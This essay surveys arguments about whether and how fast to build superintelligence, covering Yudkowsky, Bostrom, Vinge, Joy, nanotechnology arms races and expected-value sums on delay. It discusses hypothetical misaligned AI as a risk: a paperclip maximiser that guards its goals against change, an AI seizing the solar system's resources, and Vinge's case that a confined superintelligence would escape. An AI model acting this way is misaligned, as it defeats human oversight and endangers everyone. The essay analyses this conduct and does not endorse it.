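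Yudkowsky illustrated how more knowledge could settle a moral dispute by imagining a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters favor the right and the Sinisters the left, but both want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side was safer and send the cars there. This works because the two groups disagree only about how to get what they both want. If the Sinisters liked driving on the left because their ancestors had done so, accident statistics would not settle the matter. Intelligence helps greatly with disputes about means, but the question Yudkowsky had hoped to answer was what to want in the first place.

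He also considered an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, and turns the whole solar system into computers to do it. He wrote that everybody who hears the story can tell this is unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood how people make such judgments might not need crude restrictions. But an AI could understand that people would hate this and do it anyway.

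### Why intelligence doesn't bring goodness

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the standard account of what had gone wrong. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can use that skill to pursue anything, including counting the grains of sand on Boracay or making as many paperclips as possible.

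A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leads to the highest score. If a programmer changes it to pick the lowest score, it will look just as far ahead and do just as much calculation, but it will play to lose. The change doesn't make the program less intelligent, and making it more intelligent would only make it better at losing.

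The obvious reply is that chess has no moral facts to discover, and that a mind that understood what was really good might want to do it. The philosopher David Hume disagreed, holding that a belief never moves anyone to act without a desire to go with it. Bostrom thought that Hume's view supported his own thesis but that the thesis didn't need it. Even if anyone who fully grasped the moral facts would necessarily be motivated to act on them, a machine might be superb at planning and still lack the faculty that lets people grasp those facts. Or it might grasp them and have a stronger desire to do something else.

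Bostrom borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this was irrational, and he may have been right. But the man could still be very good at scheduling all his most painful appointments for Tuesdays. An AI with monstrous goals can be just as good at achieving them, whether or not people call it "rational".

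An AI also has a reason to keep the goals it has. If it wants paperclips now and lets itself become a mind that wants something else, there will probably be fewer paperclips. Bostrom had told Yudkowsky in February 1999 that a being with a fundamental value doesn't want to change it. Yudkowsky flatly disagreed, because he expected any reasoning mind to question its goals and replace them with better ones. On Bostrom's account, a paperclip maker that discovered an objective morality would learn a fact about the universe and keep making paperclips. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as an agent whose final goal is to become the kind of agent that compassion motivates. Yudkowsky's truth-seeking AI would have been another exception, but someone would have had to design it that way.

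So step 4 joins two claims that need separate support. A superintelligence would probably be better than people at finding out what is right, if there is something to find, but that ability doesn't imply that it would look for the answer or act on it.

The thesis is only about which minds are possible. Someone could accept both it and Bostrom's argument and still expect most AIs to turn out decent, for instance because people train them on human writing and reward them for being helpful. But that is a prediction about particular machines, and it needs evidence about those machines. The 1999 argument was meant to work without such evidence, because it treated goodness as something that comes with intelligence.

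### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

If a superintelligence would not be good automatically, Yudkowsky had to decide what its makers should ask of it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), dated May 2004, gave his answer. It started with a man called Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one containing a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Fred wants the diamond, so in one sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky called what Fred wants in this sense his "volition".

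The proposal was to have a superintelligence work out this kind of wish for the whole of humanity. It would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together", and it would act only where the resulting wishes agreed. The third condition deals with cases like Fred's desire to kill a man called Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts others and needs stopping, but in fact he just hates Steve, and he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill. A calmer Fred would be horrified by his plan, so the AI should not count the murder among his wishes.

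Yudkowsky listed several problems with such an estimate. A person's future wishes may be unpredictable ("spread"), contradict each other ("muddle"), or be so far from the person's present views that the person couldn't understand them ("distance"). As these increase, the AI should become less willing to act. It should also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. In his example, distant future selves have an 80% chance of placing enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can follow. That would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it might justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If human wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the AI should shut down or call a programmer.

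This keeps much of the old motive, since people still don't know what is worth doing and a smarter mind still helps them find out. But the AI now looks for the answer in human minds, whereas in 1996 Yudkowsky had expected the answer to be independent of what anyone wanted. If there is an objective morality and people would follow it once they understood it, the AI will follow it too, but the AI still has something to do if there isn't one. Bostrom (1998) had similarly suggested on the Extropians list that a superintelligence could work out whatever moral system people have, even if it shows only in how they use words such as "good" and "right".

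The plan also partly answers Fabulich's objection, because it doesn't matter if value is relative to humans when the AI serves humans. But value may also differ between humans, since two people could know everything relevant, think as clearly as possible, and still want incompatible things. Yudkowsky's AI would then leave the matter open, and if this happened often it would do very little. He also didn't want agreement to be a simple vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might defeat a weak, confused one held by 60%. Somebody would have to decide how to weigh the two before the AI started.

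There is also a risk that the AI will overrule people for their own good. Yudkowsky warned that humans should never do this sort of extrapolation to each other beyond the point where the other person would readily agree, because they are bad at it and too fond of interfering. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he described himself as strongly individualistic and said his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. He trusted an AI with the job because it would not have the human tendency to meddle. That hope is reasonable only if the AI's makers can build it without that tendency, and he thought they were nowhere near being able to do such things reliably.

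For this reason he regarded the question of what to ask for as a distraction, and compared it to "planning the Victory Party After The Revolution". He thought the hardest part was specifying any goal that would not lead an AI to wipe out humanity. A programmer who trained an AI to make people smile, for example, might end up with one that tried to cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Anyone could try to build a self-improving AI without solving this problem. Faster computers would make that easier every year, but he thought they would not help at all with making one Friendly.

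### Somebody has to build a good one

By December 2004 Yudkowsky had a new reason for building a superintelligence. In a message to the SL4 list, he wrote that the survival of humane life mattered most, and that it required somebody to build a Friendly AI before somebody else built an AI that improved itself explosively and had no such goals. He thought the Friendly AI would be harder to build. Like Vinge's, this reason assumes that someone will build a superintelligence anyway. It makes sense only if the careful builders have a real chance of finishing first.

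In the same message he explained how he had gone wrong. While he was growing up, his parents and others kept telling him that intelligence had nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought they were wrong about people, and arguing against them led him to the mistaken belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be moral. The explanation is plausible, since a more intelligent person can often see more clearly what sympathy and guilt call for. But a machine that lacks these feelings doesn't gain them by reasoning better.

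He had also stopped admiring incomprehensibility. In 1996 he wanted readers to see that they could not possibly understand a greater mind, and this was a large part of its appeal. Now he wrote that he used to talk that way when intelligence was "a sacred mystery" to him. He would not start a Friendly AI unless he could make a very strong prediction about what it would do. He missed the days when he thought he could throw promising algorithms at the problem, but he would now use only algorithms whose workings he understood.

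Yudkowsky had replaced his reason for building a superintelligence with nearly the opposite one, yet he still wanted to build it, at the institute he had helped to found. That could suggest he was rationalizing, but the new reason did change what he wanted people to do. In 1996 he thought going faster was always better, but by 2004 he thought most ways of going faster would kill everyone. When he later lost hope that the careful builders could win, he gave up the goal of building a superintelligence.

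### Yudkowsky's call to stop

That took a long time. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked Yudkowsky what he would do as king of the world, and Yudkowsky still imagined a closed "Manhattan Project" for general AI. In March 2023 he argued in *Time* magazine that governments should shut down the training of large AI systems everywhere. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods.

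Yudkowsky and Soares rely on points that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had developed. Developers train a modern AI, a huge network, until it behaves well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and nobody can tell from inspecting the network what its goals are. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to end up with strange goals that happened to produce good behavior in training, and they think a superintelligence with such goals would use the Earth's resources to pursue them. They want an international treaty that bans the development of superintelligence and monitors the advanced chips needed to train one. Many AI researchers think they are much too sure that superintelligence would cause human extinction. But the policy doesn't require certainty, since even a far smaller chance of extinction would justify a great deal of caution.

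Yudkowsky still wants greater minds. He said in 2023 that a few years' pause would not be enough to solve the problem, and that he hoped to make people smarter. If he could dictate the laws, he would make an exception for AI that worked only on biology and had not learned from Internet text. He has returned to an idea he had dismissed by 2000, and wants smarter humans to exist before anyone tries to build a superintelligence.

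The old argument still has supporters. The LessWrong poster who quotes the FAQ is looking for others who agree with it, and thinks Yudkowsky abandoned the argument because of "irrational beliefs". Another reader, in *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now?*, finds it very logical and wonders what Yudkowsky has replaced it with, given how much the Singularity now frightens him. They could fairly say that his fear doesn't refute the argument, since he had already written in 1996 that if human lives have no objective meaning, he didn't care, ethically speaking, whether the Powers ground people up for atoms.

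But the argument fails even for someone who feels that way. If there is something worth doing, an AI that only wants paperclips will never look for it, and it will have killed the people who might have. Suppose that, because most superintelligences would be like this, building one gives only a 5% chance of achieving what is truly valuable, in place of the 50% assumed earlier. With a 10% chance that anything has value, and people alone still having a 20% chance of achieving it, the sums become

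build: 0.1 × (0.05 × 100) + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5

don't build: 0.1 × (0.2 × 100) + 0.9 × 0 = 2

The chance that life has any meaning still cancels out, and not building is now four times as good.

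## Building superintelligence before nanotechnology became a weapon

Around 2000, Yudkowsky had a second, more urgent reason for building a superintelligence, which made sense even to people who didn't care about the meaning of life. He expected molecular nanotechnology to arrive within about ten years and thought people would then use it to destroy themselves. A superintelligence might stop them if somebody built it first.

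### What Drexler proposed and why a war might follow

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler expected assemblers to bring abundance and defeat disease, but he warned that machines able to copy themselves might escape. Artificial "bacteria" tougher than natural ones could destroy the biosphere within days. Nanotechnologists came to call this the gray goo problem. Drexler proposed an active shield of defensive nanomachines that would attack dangerous replicators much as an immune system attacks germs.

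In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky called "nanowar", the large-scale military use of nanotechnology, far more likely than gray goo and far more deadly. *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, was one of the papers that had convinced him.

Gubrud argued that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate and that nanotechnology would end it. A country whose factories can copy themselves can multiply its arsenal quickly at very little cost. Suppose its factories double in number every week. If it starts ten weeks before its rival, then by the time the rival has one factory it has

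2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024.

A government that sees a rival begin can't safely wait, and one that is ahead may want to attack while its lead lasts. Gubrud also expected new weapons to threaten existing nuclear forces, so countries could no longer be sure they could retaliate. Local manufacturing would replace much of the world trade that gives countries a reason to keep the peace, just as they began to compete for resources in the oceans, Antarctica and space. He thought a war would probably be "inhumanly fast and enormously destructive".

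Mike Treder argued in IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* that molecular manufacturing would also make military strength easier to hide. Nuclear weapons require large industrial programs, which other countries can detect. With molecular manufacturing, a country could test designs cheaply and then produce huge numbers of weapons overnight, so its neighbors would hardly ever know how strong it was. Treder acknowledged that this uncertainty might make some governments more cautious.

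If assemblers can do what Drexler thought, these are good reasons to fear them, but weaker reasons to build a superintelligence. Gubrud, whose paper Yudkowsky cited, wanted arms control, inspections and eventually an integrated international security system. He also counted Yudkowsky's remedy as part of the danger, writing that military production automated by advanced AI would cause the same instability as self-replicating factories.

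### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky announced the *Plan* to the Extropians list on January 1, 2000, in *SITE*, with a target date of 2010, though he wrote in the *Plan* that 2005 would be better. The plan would succeed once there was a smarter-than-human mind powerful enough to keep people from destroying themselves, and fail if anything wiped out all intelligent life in the Solar System.

He got his deadline by estimating when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the other technologies came first. His best guesses were 2010 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading. He thought money and programmers could close the ten-year gap between nanotechnology and AI, but he didn't think anyone could close the thirty-year gap for uploading. Some transhumanists trusted an uploaded human more than an AI, and he warned them not to sabotage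 AI projects, because infighting would delay both technologies and make nanowar more likely.

Yudkowsky wanted to gain ten years by starting an industry. Volunteers would write the core of an AI and give it away, as programmers had done with the Linux operating system. Companies would use it for unglamorous work, starting with finding errors in programs. Businesses spent so much on software that even a modest saving would attract investment, which would pay for better AI until someone could build a seed AI. He thought $100,000 or so would be enough to start. After he and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute that July, he dropped this plan in favor of a small private team.

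Yudkowsky also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would arrive first. People could prepare designs for self-sufficient space stations, so that part of humanity would survive a nanowar. Or they could design an AI in advance to run on the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. Such an AI would make up for a crude design by searching far more possibilities. He thought this was the best fallback, but it would mean relying on an AI that its makers understood poorly. If the prospect of nanotechnology set off a nuclear war, he expected the survivors to face the same race between AI and nanotechnology ten or fifty years later, and he suggested storing knowledge about AI somewhere it would last, possibly in Australia.

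Yudkowsky based his whole timetable on a war, but he admitted he knew little about how it would start. He had found no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or what people could do with it at each stage. He imagined many powerful organizations racing to develop weapons, blackmailing or attacking each other, and trying to keep intruders out. He wasn't sure how such a "madhouse" would end, but he thought most people on Earth would probably be casualties.

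### Superweapon or superintelligence

In the "Solidarity" section of the *Principles*, Yudkowsky made the argument without mentioning a date. He wrote that sooner or later someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people can choose only which comes first. A superweapon destroys whatever its owner points it at, but an intelligence "can have conscience". He called this the survivalist reason to be a Singularitarian.

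To support the first step, he argued that if humanity lasts another thousand years, somebody will build an AI or alter human brains, whatever safeguards are in place. In a million years, evolution alone would produce superintelligence. This is plausible, but a superintelligence in 2900 would fit this argument as well as one in 2005, so it gives no reason to hurry, and all the urgency comes from the forecast about nanotechnology.

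Yudkowsky also mentioned the Fermi paradox. If intelligent life is common, some civilizations should have built superintelligences and spread through the galaxy, yet people see no sign of them. He admitted he couldn't think of any fate for an intelligent species, good or bad, that would explain this absence. So the paradox gave him no evidence about whether it was safer to build superintelligence or nanotechnology first.

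The remark about conscience is the weakest part. An intelligence can have a conscience, since some people have one. But Yudkowsky went on to write that people could rely on the intelligence not to be "blindly destructive". A paperclip maker would destroy people knowingly, because it understood how to get more paperclips.

### Working out the odds

The *Plan* includes a method for making such choices. For each action, one estimates the probability of every future it might lead to, multiplies each probability by the value of that future, and adds up the results. In Yudkowsky's example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanowar and a 50% chance of leading to a Singularity. For another action, the chances are 20% for nanowar and 45% for a Singularity. If a nanowar is as bad as a Singularity is good, the actions score 50 − 30 = 20 and 45 − 20 = 25, so the second is better even though it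 makes a Singularity less likely.

Yudkowsky said he never did the arithmetic, because rough magnitudes were usually enough. He also warned against using the method when small changes in the estimates would change the advice.

Applied to the survival argument, the method needs three numbers: the risk that the weapon destroys humanity, the risk that the AI does, and the risk from the weapon that remains once there is a good AI to guard against it. Suppose these are 30%, 20% and 3%. If people build the AI first, humanity survives with a probability of

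(1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.03) = 0.776.

If people never build the AI, the probability is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, so building it is slightly better. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. It also includes the case where people get the weapon first and build the AI later.

| Assumption | Risk from weapon | Risk from AI | Weapon risk with a good AI | Survival, AI first | Survival, no AI | Survival, weapon first, then AI |
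| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting numbers | 30% | 20% | 3% | 78% | 70% | 56% |
| More dangerous AI | 30% | 40% | 3% | 58% | 70% | 42% |
| Less dangerous weapon | 10% | 20% | 1% | 79% | 90% | 72% |
| AI that protects poorly | 30% | 20% | 20% | 64% | 70% | 56% |

Each of the three changes makes never building the AI the better choice. If the other starting numbers stay the same, the advice reverses once the risk from the AI passes about 28%. Nobody in 2000 could tell a risk of 20% from one of 28%, so by Yudkowsky's own rule people should not have relied on this calculation.

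He would have replied that 30% was far too low an estimate of the risk from the weapon. He wrote that the future would end in destruction by nanotechnological weapons if nobody intervened, and that people therefore could not be "picky" about what kind of Singularity they got. If the risk from the weapon is 90%, and a good AI would cut it to 9%, the AI is worth building first even if it has an 80% chance of killing everyone. The chance of survival still rises from 10% to 18%. His conclusion was reasonable for someone so sure of a nanowar, though he admitted he could barely picture one.

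To protect humanity by stopping every government and terrorist group from using assemblers, an AI would need enormous power over all of them. That much power would probably also let it threaten humanity.

### Vinge and Bostrom on facing superintelligence anyway

Never building the AI is an option only if people can stop everyone from building it. Vinge thought competition made that impossible, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

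Drexler thought people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely, but Vinge disagreed. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoners. Over years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely find a way out. He also doubted that people could build rules into the machine, because any rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than machines without them, and competition would favor the unrestricted machines.

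If Vinge was right about this, competition also threatens Yudkowsky's plan, because the same pressure that makes AI impossible to prevent gives an advantage to builders who leave out the conscience. Vinge still thought people could influence the outcome, because they would start the process. He compared it to starting an avalanche, where it may not be clear which small push is the right one.

Bostrom reached a conclusion close to Yudkowsky's in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2003. He reasoned that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably develop it eventually, so people will have to face its risks at some point. Developing it before nanotechnology may spare them the risk from nanotechnology, whereas developing nanotechnology first would mean they had to survive both. The overall risk therefore seemed lowest if people built superintelligence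 "with great care, as soon as possible".

The table shows why this argument is stronger than Yudkowsky's. In every row, building the AI before the weapon gives a better chance of survival than the reverse, however dangerous the AI is. The risk from the AI reduces the chance of survival by the same proportion in both orders, so the comparison depends only on whether a good AI lowers the risk from the weapon.

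But it cancels only if the AI is equally dangerous in both cases, and hurrying could make it more dangerous. Suppose that a careful team, working without a deadline, could get the risk from the AI down to 10%, while a rushed team would get it to 40%. With the other starting numbers, rushing to build the AI first gives

0.60 × 0.97 = 0.58,

and waiting gives

0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63.

Waiting is now better, even though people have to survive nanotechnology without a superintelligence's help. The rushed team would have to keep the risk below about 35% for speed to be worthwhile. Bostrom's advice to take great care can therefore conflict with his advice to be quick, and he didn't explain how much care to give up for speed. Waiting could also make the AI more dangerous, for instance if nanotechnology supplied the computers for the crude AI in Yudkowsky's fallback plan.

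Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop mature molecular manufacturing quickly, along with weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power. Building the AI first would therefore bring molecular manufacturing sooner, but under the control of the AI or of whoever commanded it. That may be much safer than Gubrud's arms race if the AI is benevolent and has no rival. But if several governments each have an obedient AI, they may get molecular manufacturing at about the same time and have the arms race anyway.

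### Joy's call to give the technologies up

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wanted people to stop developing genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which Wired published in April 2000, he argued that these technologies were in one way more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because companies were developing them for profit, outside government laboratories, and their products might copy themselves. He warned that a single accident or malicious act could then do unlimited damage.

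Joy had admired *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, until physicists persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work. In 1999 one of them told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. He reread the book and thought a breakthrough that made assemblers possible was likely within twenty years. He also thought Drexler's safeguards were naive, because an active shield could develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect.

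Joy concluded that people should relinquish the technologies that were too dangerous and limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. Since he included intelligent robots, this ruled out Yudkowsky's remedy of building superintelligence, as well as nanotechnology weapons. His precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, because it realized that such weapons were hard to invent but would be easy for others to copy. The treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons built on the same idea. Joy accepted that checking compliance would be hard when the dangerous research was also commercial. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale and an ethical code for scientists, and he expected them to report violations even if doing so harmed them greatly.

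Yudkowsky had already argued against this kind of policy in the *Principles*, under the heading "Nonsuppression". If the Western democracies slowed or banned nanotechnology, he wrote, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead. He favored stopping dangerous technologies from spreading once they existed, but thought refusing to develop them was suicidal. If the Allies had refused to develop nuclear weapons, they might have handed victory to Hitler, or later to Stalin.

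He also thought regulation would spread. A "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would turn into a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill" that covered AI and brain implants, because anyone who looked into one of these technologies would soon read about the others. Transhumanists would then waste their effort trying to ban each other's projects, since some thought AI would save the world and nanotechnology would destroy it, while others thought the reverse. He also acknowledged that he might be wrong about which technology was needed, since AI might require hardware that only nanotechnology could produce.

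Max More answered Joy in May, in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He saw practically no chance that the whole world would give up these technologies. If only some countries did, the responsible ones would be left disarmed against the ruthless, so he wanted open societies to speed up development and work on defenses. Even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds of survival, he would not necessarily choose it, because he also valued knowledge and progress. Other people may reasonably object to his taking that risk with their lives.

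In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy about the dangers but thought that broad bans would drive research underground, where terrorists might end up with a monopoly on the expertise. He instead supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute that researchers never build machines that could replicate in a natural environment. Another safeguard would make each machine fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server, so that its owners could stop it from multiplying.

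Kurzweil took comfort from computer viruses, which had done very little damage compared with the benefits of computers. He acknowledged that they were less deadly than nanotechnological replicators, but argued that people would take a deadly threat much more seriously. That would help only if they did so before the first disaster. People learned to defend computers by suffering thousands of infections, and they might not survive the first infection by a replicator that could destroy the biosphere.

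The claim that a ban leaves a technology to outlaws holds only if outlaws can develop it themselves. Gubrud thought a serious attempt to build assemblers would cost billions of dollars and that no small team could do it soon. If he was right, a terrorist group could not build them without the discoveries of large laboratories, and a ban that stopped those laboratories would slow the terrorists too. A rival great power could continue by itself, so a ban would need its agreement. That agreement would be difficult to get, but Yudkowsky and More mostly treated the difficulty as proof that nobody should try.

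Others sided with Joy on that question. In *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* (2002), Sean Howard called for an "Inner Space Treaty" and wanted arms-control negotiators to take up nanotechnology soon.

### The missed deadline and the record of restraint

In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky gave a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020 at the current rate of progress. Drexler had predicted 2015. By late 2026 nobody had built an assembler. Laboratories make products called nanotechnology, such as carbon nanotubes and shapes folded from DNA. But Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, noted in its review of the subject that none of these lets anyone program a machine to manufacture large objects with atomic precision.

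Yudkowsky's guess of 2020 for AI was much better. AI has advanced much further than nanotechnology, without the crash program he wanted. If he had met his preferred deadline of 2005, people would have taken the risk of building a superintelligence at least twenty years early to escape a war that did not happen. Its design would also have dated from a time when, as he later admitted, he was badly wrong about how such a mind would behave.

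A mistaken forecast doesn't make the argument foolish, just as a homeowner who buys fire insurance hasn't made a mistake if the house never burns down. But the error matters a great deal here, because insurance costs a small part of what the house is worth, while Yudkowsky proposed risking everyone's lives.

Drexler argued in a 2004 paper that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines and could be inherently safe, according to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). Avoiding self-replication makes an accident much less likely, but a factory that cannot copy itself can still produce weapons. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix still listed a fast arms race leading to global war among the dangers, and suggested that international regulation might be necessary.

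The record also counts against the strongest claims that restraint is hopeless. The United States gave up its biological weapons, and most other countries never built any. Eighty years after the first atomic bombs, fewer than a dozen countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could have built them. But restraint has sometimes failed badly. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history, much as Yudkowsky and More would have predicted.

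Superintelligence would be harder to give up than biological weapons. Generals never found those very useful, since they are slow and may infect the side that uses them, whereas AI is useful to almost everyone. But a temporary ban can still be worthwhile, because a treaty that delays a dangerous technology by twenty years gives people twenty more years to make it safer. Vinge's argument is about whether someone will eventually build superintelligence, and it leaves open how long others can delay it.

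### From nanotechnology to rival AI builders

People kept arguing for building superintelligence first after nanotechnology was no longer the main threat. By December 2004, Yudkowsky was racing mainly against anyone who might build a self-improving AI without making it Friendly, rather than against assemblers. By 2011, his institute was studying competition between states over AI, and Shulman and Armstrong (2011) wrote about both arms races and the intelligence explosion.

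Military writers have since made a similar case. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, urges the "Free World" to win the race to human-level general AI, though it says the winner would still face existential risks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also treat a rival's attempt to dominate through AI as a grave danger. They describe a form of deterrence in which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for sole control, and they don't conclude that one country should get there first.

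Joy had used the atomic bomb as an example of a project that continued after its original reason was gone. Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues began building the bomb because they feared that Hitler would get one. When Germany surrendered, some of the physicists thought that perhaps they should stop. Oppenheimer argued for continuing because the new United Nations should know about atomic weapons. Joy thought it more likely that they continued out of momentum, since they had nearly reached the first test. Momentum may also have influenced the people who wanted to build superintelligence before nanotechnology became a weapon, though the danger from a carelessly built AI was real enough to justify a new argument for continuing.

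Racing against other AI builders also has different effects from racing against nanotechnology. Chemists working on assemblers in 2000 were not competing with the Singularity Institute, and would hardly have changed their pace if it had slowed down. Rival AI builders watch each other closely. When one speeds up, the others have a reason to do the same and to spend less time on safety, so a builder who races to reduce the danger from rivals may increase it. For the same reason, an agreement to slow down could make all of their machines safer, if the builders can check on each other.

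## The argument from deaths and suffering and whether it calls for haste

A drawback of slowing down is that people go on dying in the meantime. Some Singularitarians wanted a superintelligence, and wanted it soon, largely because it might end those deaths.

### Apotheosis and the Singularitarian FAQ

Yudkowsky gave this reason in the *Principles* under the heading "Apotheosis", which means becoming a god. He wrote that 150,000 people die every day and that most of the survivors "live lives of quiet desperation". He listed what he was working to stop, including child abuse, old age, poverty, stupidity and tyranny. He wanted to stop all of it permanently, and he said this was how he had got into the subject.

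He called this a hope and not a promise. He also admitted that because he was trying to help, he could look any starving beggar or cancer patient in the eye and no longer felt the ordinary guilt of living comfortably in the West. The relief is understandable, but it gave him a motive not to ask whether his work would help the beggar.

Under "Solidarity", Yudkowsky gave two reasons for not leaving the matter to a later generation. Waiting would not change humanity's basic options, and it would condemn many people then alive to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay that way. If a superintelligence can cure old age, he was right that waiting would condemn people like them. His first reason is weaker, because a later generation might know how to build a superintelligence safely, which nobody knew in 2000.

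In *Singularitarian FAQ*, Gordon Worley gave newcomers a shorter version of the argument. He wrote that Singularitarians wanted the Singularity "as soon as possible and as safely as possible" because it would save millions of lives. He also expected it to bring general enlightenment, end pain and suffering, and let people live forever or die after a while if they chose.

Worley thought that such an AI, if built with what people knew then, would very probably be unfriendly, dumb or evil. He still opposed delay, because he believed that the research that brought the Singularity closer also made it safer. That may be true of research on Friendly AI but not of faster computers, as Yudkowsky later pointed out. Where speed and safety conflict, Worley needed to say how much safety people should give up to reach the Singularity a year sooner, but he didn't.

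### How a superintelligence would keep people alive

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be so good at research that it would quickly develop mind uploading and cures for disease and aging. He also thought it could revive cryonics patients, whose bodies or brains were preserved at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine could repair them.

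Even a complete cure for aging would leave some deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked out how many years it might add. In developed countries, roughly 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. If everyone kept that risk for life, they would live for

1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years

on average. Among six billion people, about 11,500 would still die every day, in place of 150,000. Uploaded people could keep backup copies and lower the figure further, provided that a restored copy is the same person.

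### What a year's delay costs

At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people died each year around 2000. That was roughly 0.9% of the six billion then alive. Suppose that a superintelligence either kills everyone, with probability *p*, or stops all deaths at once. Suppose also that another year of work would lower the risk by *d*. The expected share of people who survive is then

build now: 1 − *p*

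wait a year: 0.991 × (1 − *p* + *d*)

If *p* is small, waiting saves more people whenever it cuts the risk by more than about 0.9 percentage points. For example, if a year's work cut the risk from 20% to 18%, the share of survivors would rise from 80% to about 81.3%. On average, about 75 million more people would survive, even after counting the deaths during the wait.

When the risk is high, a smaller improvement is enough to justify delay, because the people whom haste was meant to save are more likely to die anyway. The threshold is about 0.9 × (1 − *p*) percentage points, where *p* is the risk, so at a 50% risk it falls to about 0.45.

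The assumption that all deaths stop at once is generous mainly because superintelligence might not prevent them all. If it prevented only half, the threshold would fall by half too. The timing matters less, because if the treatments took ten years to arrive, a year's delay in building superintelligence would still put them off by a year and lead to about as many extra deaths.

The calculation also counts every death equally, although most of the people who die in a given year are old. That is reasonable if they would otherwise have lived for centuries. But if the new medicine gave each of them only ten more years, while extinction took forty years from the average person, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points. So the case for haste depends on the new medicine making lives very long.

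### Astronomical Waste

These sums leave out everyone who has not been born. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counted them, and found a cost of delay that makes 150,000 deaths a day look tiny. He imagined an advanced civilization spreading through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. With planet-sized computers, he estimated, it could get 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second from each star. A human brain needs about 10<sup>17</sup>, so the supercluster could run

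10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>42</sup> / 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup>

simulated human minds at a time. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay costs 10<sup>38</sup> potential lives, which Bostrom put at about 10<sup>29</sup> per second. For readers who doubted that a computer could run a person, he also gave a figure for ordinary biological humans. With ten billion of them around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

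Bostrom took this as a reason to put safety ahead of speed, even though it looks like an overwhelming argument for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people could realistically hurry or delay colonization by years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, starting ten million years late wastes 1% of it, which is as bad as adding one percentage point to the risk of losing all of it. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces that risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom wrote that for a utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, reducing the risk of extinction or permanent ruin should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

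Even on this argument, someone who cares only about safety should hurry if delay raises the total risk. In the same year, Bostrom argued on safety grounds for building superintelligence soon, because it might protect people from nanotechnology. *Astronomical Waste* rules out the deaths during the delay as a serious reason for haste, but only for people who think that creating a happy person is about as good as saving one.

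Many people don't think we have any reason to bring happy people into existence. On this view, which philosophers call person-affecting, we have duties only to people who exist or will exist. Bostrom considered it at the end of his 2003 paper. If nobody alive then would live to see galaxies colonized, each of them would lose about forty years of life to extinction. He thought this would be a huge disaster, but of the same order as poverty and disease.

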